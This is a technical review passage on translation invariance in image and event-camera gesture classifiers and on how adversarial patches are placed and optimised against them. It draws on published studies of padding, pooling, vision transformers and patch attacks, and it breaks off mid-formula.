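# Translation invariance and adversarial patch attacks on gesture and image classifiers

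## Background: patches, translation invariance and gesture recognition

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image, or of another sensor's output, whose content an attacker chooses freely in order to change a classifier's output. Translation invariance is the property that a classifier's output stays the same when its input shifts up, down or sideways. Many image classifiers lack this property, so their outputs depend partly on where in the frame something appears. An attacker who knows which positions affect the output most can therefore choose a patch's location as well as its content.

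Research on how translation invariance relates to adversarial patches uses ordinary photographs and hand gestures recorded with event cameras, which register changes in brightness rather than whole pictures. In this work, ignoring where an object is can easily be confused with resisting content an attacker adds, but a classifier that ignores position perfectly can still be fooled by a patch.

### Classifiers and sliding filters

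A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph stored as a grid of numbers, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people usually read as the classifier's confidence. The prediction is the class with the highest score. An attacker therefore only needs to make another class score higher than the correct one, and doesn't have to drive the correct class down to zero.

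Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. The sum tends to be large where the image resembles the pattern in the weights. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map. In a lecture example from Maji (2026), the filter is 5 × 5 pixels and the image is 32 × 32, with three colour channels. If the filter moves one pixel at a time, it fits in 28 × 28 positions, so its 75 weights produce a feature map of 784 sums. Further layers slide filters over feature maps instead of pixels, and a last stage turns the final maps into class scores.

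The same 75 weights apply at every position in the image, so identical patterns in the top left and bottom right corners produce the same sum in different cells of the map.

### Equivariance and invariance

Write T for a shift that moves the whole input by a fixed amount. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, call a function f equivariant to the shift if

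f(Tx) = T f(x),

and invariant to it if

f(Tx) = f(x).

With equivariance, the output moves along with the input, while with invariance it stays the same when the input moves. The *Dive into Deep Learning* textbook chapter *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* illustrates both with Waldo, the character children search for in crowded picture-book scenes. A map of Waldo's location has to change when he moves (equivariance), but the answer to whether he is in the picture stays "yes" wherever he stands (invariance).

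In an example from Mouton and colleagues, the input is a row of ten numbers, 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0, and the filter is 1 0 1. Sliding the filter along the row gives 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0. If the input moves one step to the right, the result is 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0, the same numbers one step further along, so the filter is equivariant. The largest number in the result is 2 in both cases, so a detector that applies the filter and then takes the maximum is invariant.

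The filter is equivariant when it moves one step at a time, apart from effects at the edges. But Mouton and colleagues say it is a mistake to believe that whole convolutional networks are translation-invariant, as do Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*. Both groups cite earlier findings that shifting an image by a single pixel can sharply change a network's output. Since exact invariance is rare, researchers often measure shift consistency instead, which is how often a classifier gives the same label to two shifted copies of one image.

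### Adversarial patches

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and the image classifier VGG16 labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker on the table and took the picture again, VGG16 labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence.

The operation behind such an attack is a masking formula. In slightly different letters from those that Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, use, it is

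x' = (1 − M)x + Mp.

Here x is the original image, p is the content of the patch, and x' is the image that reaches the classifier. The mask M is a grid the size of the image, with 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The patch therefore completely replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the rest unchanged. In Karmon and colleagues' experiments, the patch measured 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the area.

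In the formula, M sets the patch's place, size and shape, and p is its content. A moved patch has the same content in a new place, while a re-optimised patch has new content computed for that place. If a moved patch fails, its content does not work in the new place, but other content might. A displacement test moves the patch or the input and changes nothing else, though papers often use the looser word "ablation".

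An attacker can choose a patch's content freely, except that a printed patch can only contain values within the normal range of an image. Karmon and colleagues tested patches within this range and patches with values far outside it, which they compare to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. The out-of-range patches succeeded more often.

Patches differ from the older and more familiar kind of adversarial example, in which the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the whole image, x' = x + δ, and keeps it small enough to escape notice. Two common measures of its size are l-infinity, the largest change to any single pixel, and l2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a greyscale image of 299 by 299 pixels with values between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an l-infinity size of 0.01 and an l2 size of about 3. Turning a square of 42 by 42 pixels from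 black to white gives sizes of 1 and 42, although 98% of the pixels stay the same. A patch can therefore exceed any limit meant for small perturbations while staying within a limit on area. For this reason, Brown and colleagues warn that defences against small perturbations may not work against patches.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights and its gradients, which measure how much a score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of this access. Brown and colleagues tested both kinds. They computed the black-box patch on four networks and tried it on a fifth that they had no access to.

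A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one chosen wrong class, such as "toaster", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. A universal patch works on many inputs without being recomputed for each one, but it may not work on other networks. Karmon and colleagues made universal patches that work on new images and in new locations, but each is specific to one network.

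The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim, and it depends heavily on how strictly that aim is defined. Karmon and colleagues tested their universal patches, with values in the normal range, on 100 images not used to make them. The target class reached at least 90% confidence in 28.3% of attempts. With the same patches and images, the target class was the top class in 74.1% of attempts, and the network's original answer changed in 78.9%.

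An attack's measured success rate also depends on which inputs are counted. For one of their attacks, Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks on spiking convolutional neural networks for event-based vision*, count only inputs that the network had classified correctly beforehand, which excludes its ordinary mistakes. Another safeguard is the matched random patch, which has the same size and position as the attacker's patch but random content. Without this control, one cannot tell whether the attacker's content caused the misclassification or whether any disturbance in that spot would have caused it.

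The ten-number detector shows that a translation-invariant function can still be vulnerable to patches. Its output is 2 wherever the pattern sits in the row, but if an attacker replaces any one of the ten numbers in the original row with 9, the output rises to at least 9. The invariance equation compares x with Tx, a copy in which everything has shifted together. A patched image x' is generally not a shifted copy of the clean image, so the equation puts no limit on f(x'). Invariance can even help the attacker, because an attack that succeeds will still succeed when the patch and object shift together.

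### Event cameras and spiking networks

An ordinary video camera records full pictures at a fixed rate, such as 30 a second. *Event-based Vision* (Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues, 2019) explains that an event camera has no frames and that each pixel works independently. The pixel stores the logarithm of the brightness at its last event and sends a new event when the current value differs from the stored one by a set threshold. Typical sensors allow thresholds between 10% and 50% of the illumination. Each event contains the pixel's horizontal and vertical position, a time in microseconds, and a polarity that shows whether the pixel became brighter or darker. With a fixed camera under steady light, events come mainly from movement, so a waving arm produces many events and the wall behind it almost none.

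A motionless sticker on a motionless wall would produce almost no events, so a patch attack needs something that moves or flickers. Büchel and colleagues suggest a light-emitting device within the camera's view. In the recording, the patch is then a bounded region of the frame that the attacker fills with events for some period.

Before feeding events to a network, researchers often sort them into short time bins, which turns a recording into a stack of sparse grids with separate entries for the two polarities. If the bins are short enough, each cell holds either 0 or 1. An attacker can then change a cell only by adding or deleting an event, and a natural measure of a perturbation's size is the number of events added or deleted.

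Spiking neural networks suit such data because their units also communicate in brief pulses. *A New Spiking Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network (SCRNN)* (Xing, Di Caterina and Soraghan, 2020) describes how each unit adds up its weighted incoming pulses until the total crosses a threshold, then emits a pulse and resets. The layers can be convolutional, with the same sliding filters as in an ordinary network, so the question of whether the output depends on position applies here too.

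### The DVS Gesture dataset

*A Low Power, Fully Event-Based Gesture Recognition System* (Amir, Taba and colleagues, 2017) presented a gesture dataset that has become a standard benchmark for event cameras. IBM released it, and most papers call it DVS Gesture or IBM Gestures. A 128 by 128 pixel event camera recorded 29 people under three lighting conditions. In each of 122 trials, one person stood against a stationary background and performed 11 gestures in turn, for about six seconds each, giving 1,342 gesture instances. Amir and colleagues set aside 6 of the 29 people for testing, so that classifiers are scored on people they were not trained on.

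Later papers do not always use the same sample count. Xing and colleagues use 1,176 samples for training and 288 for testing, or 1,464 in all. They note that the arm roll gesture has twice as many samples as each of the others, which would account exactly for the difference. The difference is minor, but it changes the denominator of any success rate on the test set.

The dataset's eleven classes, as listed in the copy that the chip company BrainChip hosts, are hand clapping, right hand wave, left hand wave, right arm clockwise, right arm counter-clockwise, left arm clockwise, left arm counter-clockwise, arm roll, air drums, air guitar, and "other gestures", which each person invented. Six of these form three left–right pairs. The camera was on a stand and people stood still in front of it, according to *Event-based Gesture Recognition with Dynamic Background Suppression using Smartphone Computational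 Capabilities* (2018). A person's right arm therefore tends to appear on the same side of the frame in every recording, and the side alone is a strong cue for telling a right-hand wave from a left-hand wave. The two movements also differ in other ways, since they are roughly mirror images. But the rest of the body stays fairly still and produces few events that could show where the arm is relative to it, which presumably makes absolute position the easiest cue to learn.

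Position cannot distinguish clockwise from counter-clockwise circles of the same arm, which occupy the same part of the frame and differ only in the order of events. *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks* (2026) gives this as a reason to preserve temporal order, because any summary that discards it gives a gesture and its time-reverse the same representation. Discarding position carries a similar but milder risk for the left–right pairs, because the mirror-image difference in shape would remain.

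Accuracy on the benchmark is high. Amir and colleagues reached 94.59% on all 11 classes, and *Advancing Direct Training for Spiking Neural Networks with Circulate-Firing Neurons* (2026) reports 98.33%. These scores are weak evidence that a network recognises the movement itself. The test set contains new people, but they stand in front of the camera in the same way as those in the training set, so a network that relies on position loses little accuracy. Büchel and colleagues found that their gesture network's predictions depended mostly on location.

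Under these recording conditions, position is valid evidence, and a classifier gains accuracy by using it. But an attacker has no reason to keep to those conditions. If events on one side of the frame count towards "right hand wave" almost regardless of their shape, a patch placed there has an advantage in producing that label, while the same patch elsewhere may favour a different class or none. Removing the position cue would remove this advantage, but the ten-number detector suggests that doing so might also let one patch work from any position. What does an attacker gain when a classifier uses position as evidence, and what changes when a designer removes that cue?

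## How a classifier comes to depend on position

Position can affect a classifier's answer only if some part of the network lets the scores depend on where a pattern occurs and the training data make that dependence useful. Sliding filters alone don't make the scores depend on position, because they apply the same weights everywhere. In a convolutional network, position enters through the final layer, the borders of the feature maps, and the steps that shrink those maps. Vision transformers, a newer family of image classifiers, usually receive position as an explicit input.

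### An illustration with three positions

In this invented example, a gesture classifier measures the amount of motion at the left, centre and right of the frame. It multiplies these amounts by 3 to get the scores for left wave, clap and right wave respectively. A clap produces one unit of motion in the centre, (0, 1, 0), so the scores are (0, 3, 0), which the softmax function turns into 91% confidence in "clap".

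An attacker adds a patch that produces 2 units of motion at the right. The motion becomes (0, 1, 2) and the scores become (0, 3, 6), so the classifier answers "right wave" with 95% confidence. The clap is still there, and its score is still 3. If the attacker moves the same patch to the left, the scores become (6, 3, 0) and the answer is "left wave". In the centre, the patch would only make the classifier more confident in "clap". Any patch that produces more than 1 unit of motion at the left or right is enough to change the answer, even if it looks nothing like a wave, because its position alone determines which score it raises.

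A classifier could instead receive only the average motion over the three places. Adding the patch to a clap triples this average from 1/3 to 1, wherever the patch is. This classifier also can't tell the three gestures apart, because each of them averages 1/3. A real network computes hundreds of features, so it could still use the shape of the movement to tell them apart.

### The final layer

The first classifier in the example has a flattened head, a final layer with a separate weight for each feature at each position. The second uses global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions before the final decision. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) note in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that the early networks AlexNet and VGG ended in a flattened head, while later families such as ResNet and DenseNet use global average pooling.

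In April 2026, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues compared the two designs on VGG-16. They kept its pretrained convolutional layers, trained new final layers on 60,000 images from 160 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested on 10,000 images. The flattened version had 5,243,040 trainable weights, which matches 512 features at each of 8 × 8 positions, times 160 classes, plus one constant per class. The simplest pooled version had 82,080, which matches 512 features times 160 classes, plus the same constants. The extra weights let the flattened version treat the 64 positions differently.

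The researchers then shifted the test images by up to 50 pixels horizontally and vertically. Their "relative loss" is the accuracy on unshifted images minus the accuracy on shifted ones, so a relative loss of 0.09 is a drop of nine percentage points.

| Version | Input to the final layer | Mean accuracy over all shifts | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Flattened last feature maps | 0.64 | 0.09 |
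| Final | Averages of the last feature maps | 0.664 | 0.06 |
| Multi | Averages from five depths | 0.636 | 0.05 |
| Flat | Flattened last maps plus averages from five depths | 0.67 | 0.09 |

The abstract quotes a drop in loss from 0.09 to 0.05 alongside an accuracy of 66.4%, but the drop comes from the Multi version and the accuracy from the Final version, whose loss was 0.06. The Flat version is the most informative of the four because it received all the averages that Multi received and still lost nine points. Giving a network position-free features therefore does little if training can still use position-specific weights.

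The researchers added nothing to the images in this experiment, so the results don't show how any of the four versions would respond to a patch. The pooled versions were more stable than the original when the researchers shifted the images, but not when they rotated them.

### The borders

Even a tiny convolutional network can use an object's location after pooling over all positions. Kayhan and van Gemert placed the same small picture in the top left or bottom right corner of a larger image and trained a network to classify the images by corner. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5 × 5 filter, followed by a maximum over all positions. It classified the images perfectly. If its feature map had simply shifted along with the input, the maximum would have removed all information about location, and the network would have done no better than guessing.

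The dependence on position comes from the edges of the image. A filter centred on an edge pixel extends beyond the image, and most networks fill the missing values with zeros, called zero padding, to keep the output the same size as the input. For example, a filter of width three with weights 0 0 1 copies each cell's right-hand neighbour. It turns the row 0 0 0 0 1 into 0 0 0 1 0, but it turns 1 0 0 0 0 into all zeros, because the copy would land one cell beyond the left edge. The maximum of the output is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it is enough to determine which end of the row held the 1.

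Border effects can spread far from the edges because each layer passes them further inwards. In a deep network, the receptive field, the region of the input that can influence one feature, is often larger than the whole image. Kayhan and van Gemert repeated the corner task with black margins of increasing width. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations when the margin was 128 pixels wide, although no pixel in a standard 224 × 224 input is more than 112 pixels from an edge. A network with a receptive field only 33 pixels wide failed once the margins were large.

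Ordinary classifiers also carry position information without any training on location. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained one small extra layer to turn their features into a map that brightens steadily from left to right, whatever the image shows. They scored the maps by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. On natural images, the extra layer scored 0.012 when given only the pixels, 0.742 with features from VGG16, and 0.933 with features from ResNet-152. On black images, the ResNet-152 score was 0.987. Since a black image has no content, the position signal must have come from the network itself. Deeper layers of VGG16 carried more position information than shallow ones.

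When Islam and colleagues removed the zero padding from VGG16, the correlation fell from 0.742 to 0.381. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concludes that a network cannot encode position without padding. But in Kayhan and van Gemert's experiments, a network without padding depended on location even more than one with zero padding, because filters that never cross the edge cover the outermost pixels fewer times than the rest. Removing the padding therefore does not reliably remove the dependence on position. Kayhan and van Gemert recommend padding widely enough that every weight in the filter is applied to every pixel. In the example above, the output would then gain a cell for the copy that fell off the edge.

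Border effects can also weaken the response to real objects. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next. They fed the network an input of zeros and found bright and dark lines parallel to the borders of its feature maps, which grew from layer to layer. A clearly visible traffic light on one of these lines received a detection score of 7%, and moving the whole scene up or down restored the score. When the padding mirrored the edge pixels instead of adding zeros, the scores became nearly uniform across the frame.

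They also found that the usual input size makes filters use the padding unevenly. In ResNet models, filters that move two pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image use the zeros on the left and top but never reach those on the right and bottom. At 225 pixels, they use the zeros on all four sides equally. Retraining at that size raised ResNet-50's accuracy slightly, from 75.65% to 76.01%, without any additional image information.

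### Stride and pooling

Networks usually shrink their feature maps several times, which saves computation. Max pooling, a common way to do this, takes the largest value in a small window, and the window typically moves two cells at a time. The size of the step is the stride. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, uses this row as an example:

0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1

Max pooling with a window of two and a stride of two turns the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1. If the row first shifts by one step, with the number that drops off one end reappearing at the other, the result is 1 1 1 1. Averaging each result over all positions doesn't remove the difference, since the averages are 0.5 and 1.

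Taking the maximum at every position gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, and this row shifts with the input. The network loses this property when it keeps only every second number, because a shift by one step swaps the numbers it keeps for those it drops. This is aliasing, the distortion caused by sampling fine detail too coarsely. Zhang's remedy, anti-aliased pooling, blurs the row before dropping any numbers. With blurring weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the two results become 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75. The rows still differ, but both now average 0.75.

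On ImageNet, the strongest blur that Zhang tested raised ResNet-50's shift consistency from 89.2% to 91.3% and its accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain why the gain in consistency is modest. Blurring is enough for consistency in a purely linear system, but after most layers a network adds a constant to each value and sets negative results to zero, which can bring back the fine detail that the blur removed. If the constant is −0.75, for example, the first blurred row becomes 0 0.25 0 0.25 and the second becomes all zeros, so the averages differ again.

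Azulay and Weiss also took 1,000 ImageNet images, shrank each one, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. With one software library's versions of the networks, ResNet-50's prediction changed for 29% of the images and VGG16's for 11%. With another library's versions, the figures were 20% and 18%. With ordinary crops, which resemble the training images more closely, the rates were between 5% and 14%. ResNet-50 uses global average pooling and VGG16 has a flattened head, yet ResNet-50 was no more stable, so this sensitivity to one-pixel shifts can't come mainly from the final layer.

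This fine dependence differs from the coarse kind in the three-position example, where the left side of the frame favours one class and the right side another. With fine dependence, the classifier's answer varies with how the image lines up with the sampling grid, and the pattern repeats across the frame. A network that halves its maps five times has a grid spacing of 32 pixels. Border effects aside, a patch moved by 32 pixels would line up with the grid as before, while a patch moved by one pixel would not. An experimenter who moves a patch only in multiples of 32 pixels would miss the fine dependence.

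Alabau-Bosque and colleagues observed the repeating pattern directly. They trained small networks with global average pooling on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using pooling windows of 2, 3 and 4 cells. Accuracy rose and fell as the digits moved, peaking whenever the shift was a multiple of the window size. The same periodic sensitivity appeared as faint vertical bands when they tested their Multi version of VGG-16 on digits enlarged to 128 and 256 pixels. At 128 pixels, the largest loss was only about 0.04, so pooling had removed most but not all of the dependence on position.

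### Designs for exact invariance

The simplest way to avoid aliasing is to never skip a position. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. The network was exactly invariant to translation and about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling, at roughly 80%. However, the computation required rises steeply with image size, so they judged the approach impractical for larger images.

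Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, found a method that needs less computation, called adaptive polyphase sampling. A network with a stride of two can keep either the even or the odd positions of a row, and a standard network always keeps the same set. Theirs keeps the set whose values are larger overall. In Zhang's example, it keeps 1 1 1 1 rather than 0 1 0 1. A shift by one step swaps the two sets, but the network still keeps 1 1 1 1 because its values are larger. An image has four such sets instead of two, and the same rule applies. The values kept before and after a shift of the input are identical apart from a shift, so they stay that way when later steps set negatives to zero, and global average pooling then removes the shift.

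With this method, ResNet-18's shift consistency on ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 100%, and its accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. The consistency doesn't depend on training, since networks with random weights already reached 100% on CIFAR-10. But the guarantee requires circular padding, which fills the missing values at one edge with those from the opposite edge, and circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side return on the other. With zero padding and shifts produced by cropping, ResNet-18's consistency on CIFAR-10 was 95.1%, compared with 90.8% for the standard network.

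Chaman and Dokmanić also turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down. The network still gave each image the same label wherever it was positioned (100% consistency), but accuracy fell from 94.0% to 44.8%. The rule for selecting which positions the network keeps depends on the image's content, so an attacker can influence the selection by adding large values to the image.

### Vision transformers and newer models

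A vision transformer cuts an image into square tiles, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token. (Researchers call the tiles "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches.) The network then repeatedly mixes information between tokens through self-attention. This operation does not depend on the order of the tokens, so on its own it would treat an image and a scrambled copy of its tiles alike. Designers therefore add a position embedding to each token, which is a list of learned numbers that differs for each place in the image. As a result, the same tile content produces different tokens on the left and on the right.

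*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) points out that removing absolute position embeddings isn't enough to make a vision transformer invariant to shifts. Cutting an image into tiles of 16 pixels is equivalent to sliding a filter with a stride of 16, so a shift of a few pixels changes the content of every tile. Embeddings that encode only the distance between two tokens remove the dependence on absolute position, but the tiles still change. The paper's design omits position embeddings, filters out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and uses a form of attention based on sums over all positions, which a shift leaves unchanged.

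In a test on ImageNet with circular shifts, the standard version of XCiT-Small, a vision transformer, gave the same label after 91.4% of whole-pixel shifts. A version with adaptive polyphase sampling gave the same label after 100% of whole-pixel shifts but only 94.0% of half-pixel shifts. Half-pixel shifts matter because real cameras don't move in whole pixels. An alias-free version reached 99.5% for whole-pixel shifts and 99.4% for half-pixel shifts. Its accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 82.0% for the standard version, and it needs more computation.

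When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture and new content enters at the other side, so the change is not a circular shift. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated this by moving a crop by one pixel within a larger image, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The most harmful one-pixel move changed the label for 13.6% of images with ResNet-50, 6.5% with DINOv2 (a vision transformer trained without labels on a huge image collection), and 5.7% with ConvNeXt-L (a modernised convolutional network). It changed the label for 2.7% of images with a network that has a guarantee against circular shifts.

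The paper's headline figures are much higher, at about 40% for leading models and 11% for the network with the guarantee. They come from a stricter test of whether, after a shift, the network's internal features still match the image to the same photograph out of 1,300 from its class. By either measure, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L were steadier than ResNet-50, but neither was invariant. Larger models aren't always steadier, though. With OpenCLIP, another large model, the worst one-pixel move changed the label for 14.6% of images, slightly more than with ResNet-50. Shifman and Weiss made DINOv2 steadier without retraining it. Their method scores every possible crop of an image by a fixed rule and classifies only the highest-scoring one, which is usually the same crop after a small shift. The worst one-pixel move then changed the label for 1.3% of images, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

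### Why training makes use of position

All these routes only make position available. Whether a classifier relies on it depends on the training data, and the three-position example shows how the reliance develops. Write x_i for the motion at place i, p_c for the classifier's current confidence in class c, and y_c for a number that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The standard training rule for a softmax classifier changes the weight from place i to class c by

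Δw = η (y_c − p_c) x_i,

where η is a small step size. Suppose that all weights start at zero, so each class has a confidence of 1/3. A right wave with motion (0, 0, 1) raises the weight from the right side to "right wave" by 2/3 of η and lowers the right side's weights to the other two classes by 1/3 of η. The weights from the left and the centre don't change, because there is no motion there.

If each gesture always occurs in its own place, repeated training makes the weights at each place favour that gesture's class by a growing margin. A margin of 3 gives the scores in the example. Further training would increase the margin, because a larger margin always raises confidence on the training gestures. No training example combines a clap in the centre with motion at the right, so training doesn't correct the weights that the patch exploits.

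Kayhan and van Gemert built a dataset to test whether a network would rely on position in the frame even when a better cue was available. Each image contained a red block and a green block on a black background. The correct class was "red left of green" or "green left of red", so the blocks' position in the frame was irrelevant. But in the training images, the first class always appeared near the top and the second near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it.

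| Treatment of the borders | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wide zero padding (every weight meets every pixel) | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The network with ordinary zero padding scored 8.4% on the reversed images, where guessing would give 50%. It had therefore mostly learned "top" and "bottom", although the order of the colours would have been enough to tell the classes apart. The two networks that rely on position score highest in the first column, so a designer who tests only on images arranged like the training set would choose one of them. The DVS Gesture benchmark has the same weakness as such a test.

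Photographs have similar regularities. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of the dogs in ImageNet's Tibetan terrier class and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups. One-pixel shifts of typical images barely affected networks trained on such data, but the same shifts of unusual images changed the networks' answers up to about 30% of the time. Training on shifted copies of images can reduce this dependence on position, though mainly for images like those in the training set.

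The amount of training data also affects how much a classifier depends on position. *What DINO saw* (2026) trained a simple layer on DINOv2's features to label the regions of an image, then tested it on images shifted with wrap-around. The score fell only from 0.762 to 0.760, so the layer had largely ignored the position signals in the features. The researchers expect large datasets to average such signals away and see the main risk where data are scarce. Kayhan and van Gemert's results fit this view. With 50 training images per ImageNet class, the wide padding that hides location raised accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but it made little difference with the full dataset. On UCF101, a set of about 13,000 video clips of human actions, it raised one network's accuracy from 37.0% to 46.9%.

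DVS Gesture has only about 120 gesture instances per class, and position is a strong cue to the class, so a classifier trained on it without countermeasures is likely to rely heavily on position.

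## How a patch is optimised for one position or many

An attacker with full access to a classifier computes a patch much as a designer trains a network, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the patch's pixels change. The attacker also decides whether the patch has to work in one spot, a few spots or anywhere in the frame.

### The objective

Brown and colleagues look for the patch content p that maximises

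E [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ], with x drawn from X, t from T and l from L.

The target class is ŷ, for example "toaster", and Pr is the classifier's confidence in it. The operator A rotates or rescales the patch according to t, then pastes it into the image x at location l. X is a set of training images, T is a distribution over rotations and sizes, and L is a distribution over locations. E is the average over random draws from all three. Averaging over X makes the patch universal, and averaging over L makes it work in many places. Because of the logarithm, raising the target's confidence from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, so the images and places where the patch fails badly strongly influence its content.

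The attacker can't compute this average exactly, so they estimate it from samples. In each round, they take a few random images and paste the current patch into each one at a random location, size and angle. They then run the classifier and compute how a small change to each patch pixel would affect the log-confidence in the target. They nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the log-confidence, limit the values to the normal range, and repeat with new random images and placements.

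Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced this technique, called expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They used it on whole objects, including a 3D-printed turtle whose altered surface made a classifier label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photos from varied viewpoints. They observed that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

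### One location or many

The choice of L can matter a lot, as in the three-position gesture classifier, which scores each gesture only by the motion in that gesture's position. Suppose the person claps, the attacker wants "right wave", and the attacker can choose only how much motion the patch produces. If L contains only the right side, more motion always helps the attacker.

If L covers the three places equally, 2 units of motion give 95% confidence in "right wave" at the right, but 0.2% at the left and 0.01% in the centre. The average (natural) log-confidence is −5.0, which is worse than the −3.1 of a patch that produces no motion, and no amount of motion improves on −3.1. This classifier responds only to position, so no single patch can push it towards one chosen class from every position.

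Real networks also respond to shapes and textures, some of which raise the target class's score wherever they appear. Optimising a patch over many locations steers it towards these and rules out patterns that work only on one side of the frame or only in one alignment with the network's sampling grid.

Karmon and colleagues tested patches optimised for one position and for many. The patches covered 2% of the image and used pixel values outside the normal range. They first optimised each patch for one image and one location near a corner. The target class reached 90% confidence in 79% of 110 attempts and was the top class in 91%, but shifting a patch by a single pixel restored the original classification. They then optimised universal patches by drawing a new image and a new location at every step. On 100 unseen images, these patches reached 90% confidence in only 43% of attempts but still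 made the target the top class in 89%. Because the universal patches had to work on new images as well as in new locations, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in confidence came from location.

The same problem affects Brown and colleagues' remark that their patches must be much larger than attacks on a single image and location. Their example of a smaller attack changes one pixel in a 32 × 32 image, or 0.1% of the area, and fools the classifier on most images. But that attack is also untargeted, and the attacker computes it separately for each image.

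Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, came closer to isolating the effect of location. They optimised universal patches for a ResNet-50 under three placement rules: on the part of each image that most affected the classifier's output, on the part that least affected it, or at random. They then tested each patch under all three rules. Patches generally did best under the rule used to make them, but patches optimised and tested at random locations did nearly as well as those optimised for and tested on the most influential parts. Covering many locations therefore made patches only slightly less effective in this experiment. However, the most influential part is in a different place in each image, so even the non-random rules didn't keep the patch at fixed coordinates. ResNet-50 also uses global average pooling, and the loss of effectiveness could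 be greater for a network with a flattened head.

### Brown and colleagues' test

Brown and colleagues attacked five ImageNet classifiers: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In one version of the attack, they optimised a single patch on all five and averaged its success across them. In another, they optimised and tested on one network at a time. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random locations into 400 randomly chosen test images and counted how often the classifier labelled the image "toaster". Karmon and colleagues summarise the results as about 90% success for a patch covering 10% of the image. A patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign had to cover about 35% for a similar result.

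As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which was far less effective than the optimised patch at the same sizes. This is a stricter control for a targeted attack than a matched random patch, because random content would rarely produce the answer "toaster". The result shows that the optimised content does more than depict the target. However, every success rate is an average over random placements, so a patch that worked 80% of the time at every position would score the same as one that always worked at 80% of positions and never at the rest.

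Attackers still use this design. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) attacks models that control robots. For each small batch, it draws one location uniformly over the image and pastes in a patch covering 5% of the area. Other attackers restrict L to places they could physically reach. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025) targets a classifier that judges how full a trailer is, and draws locations from visible surfaces inside a simulated trailer.

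Brown and colleagues argue that their patch works because it is much more salient to the network than any real object. An ImageNet photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so on their account a network must learn to pick out the most prominent one.

Karmon and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting all the pixels in attacked images step by step until the original answer returned, then checking where the changes were. Many were outside the patch, and in some images the patch hardly changed at all. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, used Grad-CAM, a method that maps which regions contribute most to a network's answer. With their own patches, the peak of the map lay outside the patch in 54% of attacked images for ResNet-50 and 81% for Swin Base, a vision transformer. However, they designed these patches to be inconspicuous, and in their illustration the peak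 does fall on Brown and colleagues' patch. Salience may therefore explain why some patches work, but a patch can succeed without it.

### Training over a range of poses

A printed patch also turns and changes size as the camera moves. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, measured how the range of poses used in optimisation affects success over a wider range. Their measure, mean Attack Success over Transformations (mAST), is

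mAST = (1/|C|) Σ_c [ 1/(β − α) ∫ S_c(φ) dφ ],

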